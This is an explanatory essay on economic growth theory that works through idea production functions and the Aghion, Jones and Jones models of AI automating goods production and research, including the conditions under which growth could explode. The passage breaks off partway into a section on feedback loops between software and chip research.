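# Could AI-driven idea production sustain economic growth? Aghion, Jones and Jones style models and the technological frontier

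## Why long-run growth depends on new ideas

Economic growth is the rise in how much an economy produces per person. In the United States it has run at about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. In *Growth and Ideas*, Charles Jones (2004) estimated that average American income had risen from about $1,800 in 1850 to $33,000 at the time of writing. He thought even this understated the change, since Americans in 1850 had no antibiotics and could expect to live only about 40 years. Economists trace most of the long-run rise to new ideas, meaning designs, methods and scientific results that let people get more out of the same raw materials.

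Until now, people have produced the new ideas that drive long-run growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked what happens to growth when machines do part or all of that work. Their equations allow outcomes ranging from ordinary steady growth to income that becomes infinite at a finite date. The outcome depends on a handful of parameters, most of which come from older theories of why growth happens.

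### Why more machines are not enough

A second tractor increases the harvest on a farm with ten workers and one tractor, but an eleventh would sit mostly unused. Robert Solow built these diminishing returns into the standard growth model in 1956. In that model, a society invests a fixed fraction of its output in capital (machines, buildings, vehicles), and a fixed fraction of the capital wears out each year.

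Suppose output rises with the cube root of capital, a common textbook choice. Doubling the capital behind each worker raises output per worker by only 26 percent. Investment also rises by 26 percent, but wear and tear doubles. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. A society that saves more reaches a higher level of income before this happens.

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, estimated how a permanent rise in investment affected growth in advanced economies. Investing an extra percentage point of GDP every year raised growth at first, but the effect was negligible after about six years. By then, output per person was about 1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

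### What makes an idea different

In Solow's model technology improves, but nobody in the model improves it. Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, brought the inventors in, and began with a distinction between two kinds of good. A tractor is rival: if one farmer is driving it, another can't. An idea is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a recipe of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhoea. Saving one more child takes more salt and sugar, but nobody has to discover the recipe again. (Skills are a different matter. A chemist who knows the recipe can only be in one place at a time, so Romer counts human skill as rival.)

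Romer's example shows how this affects production. Suppose 10,000 hours of engineering yield a design for a 20-megabyte disk drive, and a factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer writes "trillion", an error that doesn't affect the argument.) A second identical factory needs its own workers and machines but can use the same design, and it brings output to 4 million megabytes. If the engineers instead spend 20,000 hours and design a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories make 6 million megabytes, so doubling every input, including design work, triples output.

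In symbols, let A stand for ideas, X for all the rival inputs and F for the output they yield together:

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)

Economists call the second property increasing returns to scale. It avoids Solow's problem because a new spreadsheet program helps everyone who has a computer, not just one worker as another computer would. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

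Increasing returns also make it hard for competitive markets to fund research. If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the revenue covers the factory and the workers but leaves nothing for the engineers who designed it. To pay for the design, a firm has to charge more than that, and in Romer's model patents allow it to. The resulting profits motivate research, so anything that cuts them short can weaken the incentive to do it.

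### The idea production function

How fast, then, do ideas accumulate? The models answer with an idea production function, which in its simplest form is

Ȧ = S A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, Ȧ ("A-dot") is the number of new ideas per year, and S is research labour. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually estimate A using total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital.

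The exponent φ, the spillover parameter, measures how past discoveries affect current research. It is positive if they make new discoveries easier, as the periodic table helps a chemist, and negative if they make new discoveries harder because people make the easy ones first. Jones compares the negative case to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Both effects are presumably present in real research, and φ is the net effect.

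Living standards depend on percentage growth, so divide both sides by A:

Ȧ/A = S / A^(1 − φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator grows as ideas pile up, and it drags the growth rate down. Only a growing S can hold it up. For the growth rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at n, the growth rate of researchers. The bottom grows at (1 − φ) times gA, the growth rate of ideas. Setting the two equal gives

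gA = n / (1 − φ)

The economy also tends towards this rate. When ideas grow faster than this, the denominator grows faster than the number of researchers and idea growth slows; when ideas grow more slowly, idea growth speeds up. The quantity 1 − φ is the difficulty parameter. The larger it is, the more quickly each further percentage point of improvement becomes harder to find. Percentage improvements can become harder to find even when φ is positive. At φ = 0.5, each researcher finds more new ideas per year than earlier researchers did, but ideas found per researcher grow more slowly than the stock of ideas.

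Romer assumed φ = 1. The denominator then equals 1 whatever the stock of ideas, and a constant number of researchers delivers constant growth for ever. Romer was candid about this, calling unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model to fit the historical record, which meant letting φ fall below 1. To see how much hangs on this, take an economy whose ideas grow at 2 percent a year to begin with, and compare φ = 1 with φ = 0:

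| Yearly growth of ideas | Start | Year 35 | Year 70 | Year 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1, constant number of researchers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| φ = 1, researchers growing 2% a year | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| φ = 0, constant number of researchers | 2% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| φ = 0, researchers growing 2% a year | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The number of researchers has grown a great deal. Jones counted fewer than 200,000 American scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan's number more than tripled between 1965 and 1987. If φ were 1, productivity growth should have risen sharply in both countries, but it showed no upward trend in either, nor in France or Germany.

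One way to defend φ = 1 is to apply it to each product line separately. In models such as Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects*, a growing research workforce spreads over a growing number of products, so no single product gets more research than before and growth stays level. Jones (2021) responds in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that research has also become harder within single products, including computer chips and corn, and puts φ at about −2 for the American economy as a whole. His argument seems stronger, though estimates of φ vary widely across industries.

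In models with φ below 1, called semi-endogenous growth models, a one-time doubling of the number of researchers raises growth only temporarily. If φ = 1, the doubling raises growth from 2 to 4 percent permanently. If φ = 0 and the number of researchers otherwise grows at 2 percent a year, growth jumps from 2 to 4 percent, loses half of the gain in about 20 years and drifts back to 2 percent. The stock of ideas ends up twice as large as it would have been, which economists call a level effect. At φ = −2, it ends up only 26 percent larger.

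Even so, level effects can last a long time. Jones calculated how long growth would take to fall halfway from 2 percent to a long-run rate of 1 percent. It takes 14 years with a difficulty parameter of 3, and about two centuries with 0.2, the estimate for computer chips.

### When the supply of researchers stops growing

If steady growth needs ever more researchers, a country can supply them for a time by moving a larger fraction of its people into research. But that fraction can't exceed one, so in the long run n, the growth rate of the number of researchers, settles at the growth rate of the population.

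The United States has been living on the other sources. Jones split the 2 percentage points of yearly American growth since about 1950 into its parts, admittedly on the back of an envelope:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger fraction of people in research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Better allocation of talent and resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
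| Larger fraction of people in work | 0.2 |

Only population growth can go on indefinitely. Once the rest run out, this accounting leaves growth of about 0.3 percent a year.

Even that may be optimistic. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003, but by 2.1 percent a year from then until 2018. Women in high-income countries had 1.7 children each on average in 2015–2020, fewer than the two or slightly more needed to keep a population from shrinking. Under these equations, if the number of researchers falls steadily, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. For example, if ideas initially grow at 2 percent a year and the research force shrinks by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas approaches three times its starting level when φ = 0. Even with Romer's φ = 1, it levels off at a bit over seven times the starting level.

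Jones sees much untapped talent in countries such as China and India, and among women, who made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. Jones calculates that having seven times as many researchers worldwide would eventually make incomes 1.9 times as high as they would otherwise be, a large but one-time gain. Better schooling cannot raise incomes indefinitely either, because lifespans limit how long people can study.

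Factories can build more machines without waiting for anyone to be born and educated. If machines can do research, S no longer depends on population size, and n depends on how fast the machines increase in number and improve.

### Tasks, automation and weak links

That "if" is complicated because research involves many different jobs. Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation, which Aghion and colleagues build on, treats production as a set of tasks. At first, people do all of them. A task is automated when it switches from labour to capital, and f is the share of tasks automated so far. Automated tasks continue to yield gains after the switch because machines keep improving. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that in key sectors of the American economy, the productivity of capital at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour.

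How much one automated task is worth depends on the tasks around it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. (Precisely, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two tasks shifts when their relative price changes by 1 percent.) Take a laboratory with two equally important tasks: calculation, which machines do, and choosing what to test, which people do. Call the amounts x₁ and x₂, and let output be

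Y = (½x₁^ρ + ½x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

At σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of x₁ times x₂. Both tasks start at 1, and so does output. Now let the machines improve:

| Output of the laboratory | 100 times the calculation | 10,000 times the calculation | 100 times the calculation, nobody choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| σ = 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 25 |

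Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between computation and people's choices about what to compute. If σ is 2, research can continue without people, though they still help. If σ is 1, people are essential, but enough computation can still raise output without limit. If σ is 0.5, more computation can at most double output, because human choice becomes a weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and holds back the total. Jones (2026) makes a similar point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, noting that computers invert matrices extremely fast but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

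When σ is 0.5 and the calculation becomes a hundred times more plentiful, its share of the value of output also falls from a half to about 1 percent. Spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly, a pattern that William Baumol described in 1967 and economists call the cost disease.

The twentieth-century American record is consistent with weak links (σ below 1) but does not prove them. Zeira's model sets σ at 1, and its long-run growth rate is g/(1 − f), where g is the growth rate of technology and f is the automated share of tasks. Raising f from a third to a half would lift growth from 1.5g to 2g and increase capital's share of national income. Yet American growth and the capital share stayed fairly steady for most of the century, despite the spread of assembly lines, trucks and computers. A σ below 1 can explain this, because cheap automated goods lose their share of spending as fast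 as automation adds to it. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a rival explanation, in which people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones.

### Balanced growth and explosions

On a balanced growth path, every quantity grows at a constant rate, possibly zero. An economy that moves from 2 percent growth to 4 percent and stays there has moved to a faster balanced path. Growth is explosive when the rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of explosive growth.

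In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. Romer's equation produces this pattern when the research force keeps growing. For example, the growth rate could rise from 2 percent to 4, then 8, then 16.

In a Type II explosion, also called a singularity, output reaches infinity at a finite date. This can happen when better technology produces more researchers, who produce better technology. Suppose the research input grows in proportion to the stock of ideas, and let φ = 1 with growth starting at 2 percent, so that Ȧ = 0.02A². The growth rate then doubles every time the stock of ideas doubles. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first 50 years. With φ = 0.5, the singularity comes at year 100 instead. Because actual output cannot be infinite, the equation must stop describing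 the economy by that date, and the dispute is over how far growth would get before then.

### Three meanings of "frontier"

The word "frontier" turns up all over this literature, and it covers three separate questions.

Growth also depends on how far a country or firm is from the technological frontier, the best technology known anywhere. A country well behind the frontier can grow quickly by copying, even if nobody in the world has a new idea. The formula n/(1 − φ) therefore describes the world as a whole, or at least the countries that do most of its research. As Jones remarks, nobody believes that Luxembourg or Singapore grows only on the ideas of its own researchers. AI could change copying as well as invention. Aghion and colleagues imagine machines that learn to imitate frontier technology almost at once. They suspect this would be bad for poor countries, which may be unable to borrow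 the money to buy the machines.

"Frontier" can also refer to recombination distance, meaning how different the ideas an inventor combines are from each other. Many new ideas are combinations of old ones, and the supply of combinations is practically endless. Twenty steps in a chemical process can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, and someone who had tried one every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked how many of these combinations are "like chicken ice cream". If most are useless, the scarce skill is knowing which to try, and an AI trained on text from every field might be good at that. Aghion and colleagues allow that AI could make ideas easier to find in this way.

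Research may be getting harder because each generation must learn more before it can add anything, and a machine that absorbs the whole literature could escape that burden. Or it may be getting harder because the best discoveries have already been made, in which case AI would search better but would not increase what is left to find. Both explanations predict a rising number of researchers and flat productivity growth, so those trends can't show which is right. A value of φ estimated from human research may therefore not hold for machines.

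## The Aghion, Jones and Jones model of automated research

Machines have been taking over parts of research for a long time. Aghion and colleagues list data analysis, mathematical problem-solving and genome sequencing among the tasks automation has already changed. They model research as economists had earlier modelled factory work, as a set of tasks, with machines doing a share f of them. The effect of automation on growth then depends mostly on σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and on φ, which measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones.

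### Zeira's machines and Baumol's cost disease

The task framework comes from Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which studies inventions that save labour but require more capital. A firm adopts such an invention only if wages are high enough to make the saving worthwhile. Zeira concluded that only highly productive countries adopt these inventions, and that adopting them widens their lead.

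In the simplest version of Zeira's model, σ is 1 and output is

Y = A K^f L^(1 − f)

where K is capital and L is labour. If society invests a fixed fraction of its output, capital eventually grows as fast as output does. Let output per worker grow at g_y and technology at g. Then g_y = g + f g_y, which gives g_y = g/(1 − f). With g at 1 percent and f at a third, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent a year. Technology adds one percentage point directly, and the extra machines that the higher output pays for add the other half point.

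Since this formula wrongly implies that American growth should have sped up as automation spread, Aghion and colleagues keep Zeira's tasks but set σ below 1. This brings in Baumol's cost disease, because the tasks that improve slowly now hold back the rest. Machines spread evenly over the automated tasks, with K/f on each, and people over the remaining ones, with L/(1 − f) on each. After some rearranging, output becomes

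Y = F(BK, CL), where B = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)) and C = (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

F combines its two inputs with the same elasticity σ. When f rises, C goes up and B goes down. Automation therefore affects output as if workers had become more productive and capital slightly less productive, even though the workers themselves have not changed.

The case of σ = 0.5 makes it less odd. Imagine a job that passes through every task in turn, and suppose that doubling the people or machines on a task halves the time it takes. Machines are so plentiful that their tasks take almost no time. Now automate half of the tasks that people still do. Only half as many slow steps remain, and each has twice as many people on it, so the job goes through four times as fast. In the formula, 1 − f has halved and C has quadrupled. (All this requires machines to be more plentiful per task than people. Otherwise it would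 not pay to hand tasks over to them.)

Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at about 2 percent a year. Capital's share of income rises from zero to about a third and stays there, even though machines end up doing nearly all the tasks. People earn the other two-thirds from an ever-smaller share of tasks, because the automated tasks have become cheap.

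In *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, a public review of the chapter, the economist Philip Trammell (2023) thought this result deserved a place in most introductions to growth theory. Steady growth with steady income shares normally requires technology that makes workers more productive. The simulation reconciles this requirement with the fact that most visible progress is in machines.

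It does so only if machines never get better at the tasks they already do. Growth accelerates in another simulation, where Aghion and colleagues also let technology improve by 2 percent a year and set the pace of automation to keep capital's share constant.

### One round of automation in research

To isolate the effect on research, Aghion and colleagues let people make all the goods, so that Y = AL. Machines work only in research, alongside S researchers:

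Ȧ = A^φ F(BK, CS)

Suppose that a breakthrough hands a batch of research tasks to machines, after which automation stops. The result depends on σ.

With σ below 1, the researchers eventually become the bottleneck. Machines multiply as the economy grows, so research runs short of people, and the equation approaches

Ȧ = C S A^φ

This is the ordinary idea production function with the number of researchers multiplied by C. The breakthrough raises C once. If φ is below 1, this increase has only a level effect, and growth returns to n/(1 − φ), where n is again the growth rate of the number of researchers.

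Such a level effect can be very large. Let σ be 0.5 and let f rise from a half to three-quarters, which quadruples C. For growth to return to its old rate, A^(1 − φ) must also quadruple. The long-run results are:

| Spillover parameter | Effect of the breakthrough, once machines are plentiful |
|---|---|
| φ = 1 | Growth is four times as fast for ever |
| φ = 0.5 | 16 times as many ideas as otherwise, same growth rate |
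| φ = 0 | 4 times as many ideas, same growth rate |
| φ = −2 | 1.6 times as many ideas, same growth rate |

The gains take time to arrive. If φ = 0 and the research force grows by 2 percent a year, then after 35 years the stock of ideas is 2.5 times what it would otherwise have been, and half of the eventual gain has arrived.

With σ equal to 1, a single round of automation can raise the growth rate permanently. Ideas raise output, part of the output goes into machines, and the machines find more ideas. Because machines never lose importance as they multiply, this feedback keeps its strength. The idea production function is now Ȧ = A^φ K^f S^(1 − f), apart from a constant. If everyone's numbers grow at n, capital grows at gA + n, and a steady growth rate has to satisfy

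(1 − φ) gA = f (gA + n) + (1 − f) n, so gA = n/(1 − φ − f)

Take φ = 0 and n = 1 percent. Growth is 1 percent a year without machines, 2 percent when they do half of the tasks, and 4 percent when they do three-quarters. As f approaches 1 − φ the denominator shrinks to zero, and from that point on no steady rate exists. (If the population is constant, n is zero, and below this threshold growth fades away with or without the breakthrough.)

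With σ above 1, researchers are no longer essential, and as machines accumulate, research output becomes roughly proportional to K. Since K grows along with A, Ȧ becomes proportional to A^(1 + φ), and A reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is positive. This requires no further automation, only that machines do some fixed share of the tasks, however small. Aghion and colleagues treat σ below 1 as the natural case partly because ordinary saving and investment would otherwise have been enough to set off an explosion. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how far below 1 the elasticity is, and the size of the gains depends heavily on that.

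### A little more automation every year

Suppose that machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year, with σ still below 1. Automation is modelled as continuing because progress in AI is unlikely to come all at once and then stop.

The share of tasks left to people, 1 − f, now shrinks at the rate θ. Because C equals 1/(1 − f) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), it grows at

gC = θ/(1 − σ)

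Effective research labour, CS, therefore grows at gC + n. It takes the place of the number of researchers in the idea production function, so the steady growth rate becomes

gA = (gC + n)/(1 − φ)

Without automation, gC is zero and the formula is the old n/(1 − φ).

For example, let θ be 1 percent, σ 0.5 and φ 0.5, and let the number of researchers stay constant, so that n is zero. Then gC is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 percent a year, and gA is 2/(1 − 0.5), or 4 percent, twice the historical American rate, even without population growth. The researchers remain necessary throughout, though they work on fewer and fewer tasks. If they begin with all of them, they still do half after 69 years, a tenth after 230 years and a hundredth after about 460.

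The answer is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. With φ at 0.5 and n at zero, yearly growth would be:

| | θ = 0.5% | θ = 1% | θ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| σ = 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| σ = 0.75 | 4% | 8% | 16% |

In lecture slides on the chapter, Aghion and colleagues ask whether automation can replace population growth, and answer "Maybe!" Automation boosts growth only while machines keep taking over new tasks. If they stop, gC drops to zero and growth gradually returns to n/(1 − φ).

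The formula also holds only if machine input grows faster than effective research labour, because it assumes that researchers are the scarce input (footnote 10 of the chapter). In the 4 percent example, capital grows by 4 percent a year and effective research labour by only 2 percent, so this condition is met.

With a constant number of researchers, capital grows at gA = gC/(1 − φ), which exceeds gC only if φ is positive. If φ were −2, Jones's estimate for the American economy as a whole, capital would grow by 0.67 percent a year while effective research labour grew by 2 percent. Research would then run short of machines, and people would go back to doing tasks that machines could do. Growth would depend on how fast machines accumulate, and it would fade towards zero. So if φ is that low, steady automation cannot replace population growth in this model.

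(A growing population loosens the condition to φ > −n/gC. With n at 1 percent and gC at 2 percent, φ would have to be above −0.5.)

### Machines in every task

In all the cases so far with σ below 1, people still do some of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues next consider what would happen if every task were automated, first in goods production and then in research.

If machines make all the goods, including more machines, then Y = AK. Here A is the output that a unit of capital yields in a year. With a fraction s of output going into investment and a fraction δ of capital wearing out, output grows at

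gY = g + sA − δ

where g is the growth rate of A. Diminishing returns to capital have disappeared, because a new machine no longer needs a person to run it.

Suppose that capital initially yields 35 percent of its value in output each year, society invests 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out annually. If technology (A) improves by 2 percent a year, output at first grows by 2 + 7 − 5 = 4 percent. After 35 years A has doubled and output growth is 11 percent, and after 70 years growth is 25 percent. This accelerating growth is a Type I explosion. Trammell points out that technology doesn't have to improve at a steady rate for this to happen. Under the ordinary idea production function with a constant population, A grows ever more slowly in percentage terms but never stops rising, so output growth still increases without limit.

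Automating all of research has a stronger effect if φ is positive. Let people go back to making the goods, so that Y = AL, and let machines find all the ideas:

Ȧ = K A^φ

More ideas mean more output, more output means more capital, and more capital means more research. Capital therefore rises along with ideas. As a simplification, replace K with A, which gives

Ȧ = A^(1 + φ)

The growth rate is now A^φ, so for positive φ it increases with every new idea. To solve the equation, look at A^(−φ), which shrinks as A grows. Its rate of change is −φ A^(−φ − 1) Ȧ, which is simply −φ. It therefore falls in a straight line from A0^(−φ), where A0 is the stock of ideas at the start, and reaches zero at

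t* = 1/(φ A0^φ)

When A^(−φ) reaches zero, A is infinite. Since A0^φ is the starting growth rate, the date is easy to work out. With growth of 2 percent to begin with and φ = 0.5, it is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. With φ = 0.1 it would be 500 years. The table follows the growth rate for three values of φ:

| Growth of ideas | Start | Year 50 | Year 75 | Year 90 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
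| φ = 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 20% | infinite |
| φ = 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| φ = −0.5 | 2% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Growth would rise from 2 to 4 percent over the first half of the period, and most of the acceleration would come at the end.

Replacing K with A was a shortcut, and the date of the explosion depends on saving and on the initial capital stock. But Aghion and colleagues show that the explosion still occurs when capital has its own equation. Without depreciation, and in units where investment equals A, ideas grow at the rate K A^(φ − 1) and capital grows at the rate A/K. These rates can't stay equal, because then K/A and the growth rate of capital would be constant while the growth rate of ideas kept rising. So ideas eventually grow faster than capital. The product of the two growth rates is A^φ, so the larger one, that of ideas, must exceed A^(φ/2). By the argument above,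 that is enough for a singularity.

If φ is negative, fully automating research still helps growth but doesn't make it explode. Using one published estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, Trammell and Korinek (2023) calculate in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that full automation would raise steady growth from a third to half of the population growth rate. With a constant population, growth would still fall toward zero.

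### Explosion with people still at work

A singularity doesn't strictly require machines to do everything. Suppose σ is 1 in both sectors, so that no task is ever a hard bottleneck, and write

Y = A^η K^α L^(1 − α)

Ȧ = K^κ S^λ A^φ

Machines do a share α of the tasks in goods production and a share κ of the tasks in research. The exponent η measures how strongly ideas raise output, and λ measures how strongly extra researchers raise the flow of ideas. Population and the number of researchers are constant, and φ is below 1. Whether growth explodes depends on

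γ = [η/(1 − α)] × [κ/(1 − φ)]

If γ is above 1, there is a Type II explosion. If γ is exactly 1, growth is steady even with a constant population, and if γ is below 1, growth fades unless the population grows.

Each bracket describes one half of a feedback loop. Capital eventually keeps pace with output, so K is proportional to A^η K^α, and therefore to A^(η/(1 − α)). This means that 1 percent more ideas leads to η/(1 − α) percent more capital. Similarly, 1 percent more capital leads to κ/(1 − φ) percent more ideas. Going once round the loop multiplies a gain by γ. If γ is 0.8, a gain of 1 percent is followed by smaller and smaller gains of 0.8 percent, 0.64 percent and so on, whereas if γ is 1.2, each gain is larger than the one before.

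If α, κ and φ are all a half, γ equals 2η, so growth explodes when η exceeds a half, with people still doing half of the work in both sectors. Setting η to 1 instead, the share of research tasks that machines have to exceed is:

| Share of research tasks needed for an explosion | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do 1/3 of goods tasks | 33% | 67% | impossible |
| Machines do 1/2 of goods tasks | 25% | 50% | impossible |
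| Machines do 3/4 of goods tasks | 13% | 25% | 50% |

Automation in factories and offices can thus make up for ideas being hard to find. In the bottom row, growth can explode at φ = −1, although automating research alone would never cause this.

The condition requires σ to be exactly 1. If σ is even slightly lower, growth can't explode as long as people keep a fixed share of the tasks. But the limit on how much machines can boost research may be so high that it hardly matters for a long time. If machines do 90 percent of research tasks, adding more of them can eventually multiply the effective number of researchers by up to 100 when σ is 0.5, and by up to 10 billion when σ is 0.9.

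A γ above 1 does lead to a singularity, but the published proof contained a mistake. The last line of its chain of inequalities collected the exponents into γ − 1, when they add up to η + α + κ + φ − 3. With α, κ and φ at 0.5 and η at 0.6, γ − 1 is 0.2, but the exponents add up to −0.9, so the chain doesn't establish that growth speeds up. Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, as Jones acknowledges in a margin note on the corrected copy. Trammell's review had found five errors in the chapter beyond the five already corrected, and none of them overturned the chapter's main conclusions.

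Jones had long suspected that a shorter proof existed and considered the problem a good test for AI models. In December 2025 he gave it to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. He posted the answer in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026), adding that he wished he had thought of it in 2017.

The proof starts by replacing K with k = K^(1 − α) and A with a = A^(1 − φ). This removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Leaving wear and tear aside, what remains is

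k̇ = c₁ a^p and ȧ = c₂ k^q, where p = η/(1 − φ) and q = κ/(1 − α)

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and pq = γ. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that k^(q + 1) eventually grows in proportion to a^(p + 1). Substituting this into the second equation makes ȧ proportional to a^(q(p + 1)/(q + 1)). As with A^(1 + φ), a reaches infinity at a finite date if that power is above 1, which happens exactly when γ is above 1. With the numbers for which the published proof fails, p is 1.2, q is 1 and the power is 1.1. Wear and tear doesn't change the result, because it grows only in proportion to k, and the other term eventually grows faster.

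In the formula, η/(1 − α) grows without limit as machines take over the last goods tasks and α approaches 1. γ then exceeds 1 however hard ideas are to find, as long as machines also do some research. Full automation of both sectors therefore always produces a singularity in this model. Trammell thought this could have been the headline result and regretted that the chapter never quite states it.

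### Superintelligence first, growth second

So far the explosion has come from automation spreading through the economy. Many futurists tell the story in a different order, in which an AI first improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, and economic growth follows. Aghion and colleagues model this by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. The AI's productivity at cognitive tasks follows

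Ȧ_cog = A_cog^(1 + ω)

This is the equation for fully automated research, with ω in place of φ. If ω is positive, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

Output need not follow. If σ is below 1, physical tasks are essential, and infinitely good thinking leaves them as the bottleneck. Someone still has to pour the concrete. The superintelligence can make a larger difference through research, by inventing better ways of doing physical work. Suppose that productivity at physical tasks follows

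Ȧ_phys = A_cog^μ F(K, L)

with μ above zero. Then physical productivity explodes along with intelligence, and so does output. But this equation simply assumes that enough intelligence can overcome any physical obstacle. Aghion and colleagues note that one could just as well put a fixed ceiling on A_phys, in which case the explosion in intelligence would not carry over to output.

Published predictions of a "singularity" refer to different events. Aghion and colleagues interpret the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction as a Type II explosion. They interpret the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 as the start of a Type I explosion, when growth starts to accelerate.

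### Where the explosions can fail

Aghion and colleagues do not forecast any of these explosions, and they describe several ways in which each could fail to occur. The simplest is that only humans can do some essential tasks. In that case, growth may still be faster than without AI, but the explosions that need no labour cannot occur if σ is below 1.

New ideas may also become too hard to find. If φ is zero or negative, fully automated research doesn't produce explosive growth on its own, and Aghion and colleagues think the evidence, on average, points to low values. AI might escape the growing burden of knowledge but would still face a shrinking pool of discoveries. In their words, it "may resolve a problem with the fishermen" without changing what is in the pond. Self-improvement could face the same limit, since better AI designs may also become harder to find, which would make ω negative.

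Even complete automation and superintelligence would still be bound by the laws of nature. Colossus, the British code-breaking computer of 1943, performed about 500,000 operations a second. The Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight reached about 90 million billion in 2016, more than 100 billion times as many. Power plants have improved modestly by comparison, and Carnot's theorem limits the share of heat they can ever turn into work. With steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 27 °C, the limit is about 66 percent.

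With σ below 1, tasks that improve slowly matter more. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a superintelligence makes four-fifths of all tasks effectively instantaneous, but can do nothing for the remaining fifth. Output rises fivefold, or 25-fold once all people and machines move to the remaining tasks. After that, growth depends entirely on progress in those tasks. Aghion and colleagues see the history of computing as a warning, because enormous gains in computing speed did not accelerate economic growth. That seems fair, although the computers of that period did arithmetic, and people still did most of the thinking in research.

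In an appendix to the chapter, AI slows growth by making each invention obsolete sooner, which discourages the people still needed for part of the inventing.

All of these results make the simplifying assumption that society always invests the same fraction of its output. Seth Benzell, one of the chapter's two reviewers, objected that automation could shift income from young workers, who save for retirement, to older people, who spend it, leaving less money to invest in machines. Aghion and colleagues replied that they agreed with both reviewers on every point. The objection is probably less serious for the extreme cases. Trammell and Korinek show that when machines can replace people throughout production and keep improving, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption.

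In a larger simplification, Aghion and colleagues also take automation as given and free of cost. People in the model must save to build machines, but nobody has to work out how a machine could do a task that only people could do before. The automated share f simply rises at a rate θ that the modeller chooses. The slides describe automation as exogenous and at "just the right rate", and raise the question of whether a growing population might be needed to drive it.

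If so, gA would still depend on population, but the dependence would be hidden in θ. The error could also go the other way, since better technology might speed up automation. Trammell notes that when automation is itself a product of research, growth is explosive for some parameter values. Later models fill this gap in different ways. Jones and Tonetti make the automation of both goods and ideas depend on choices within the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the explosion condition to many research sectors that feed into one another.

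## The case that automated research makes growth explode

Aghion and colleagues model all research with one equation and a single value of φ. If φ is about −2, Jones's estimate for the American economy as a whole, automating research speeds up growth but doesn't make it explode. Economists who take an explosion seriously reply that this average doesn't represent the research that matters most, which is in the software and chips that AI runs on. Both have improved with far less effort per step than technology in general. Machine researchers are also made of software and chips, so progress in these fields adds researchers who can produce more of it.

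Davidson and Halperin, with Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, turned this reply into a model. They divide research into sectors, each with its own difficulty parameter, and let progress in one sector speed up research in the others.

### Two feedback loops

Suppose that machines do all the research on software and chips. Doubling the efficiency of software lets the same chips run twice as many machine researchers, and doubling the speed of chips has the same effect. If the difficulty parameter is 1.5 in both fields, then each time efficiency doubles in a field, a further 1% improvement in that field takes 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

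| | Research force | Research needed per percentage point | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only software doubles | 2 times | 2.8 times | 0.7 times |
| Software and chips both double | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |

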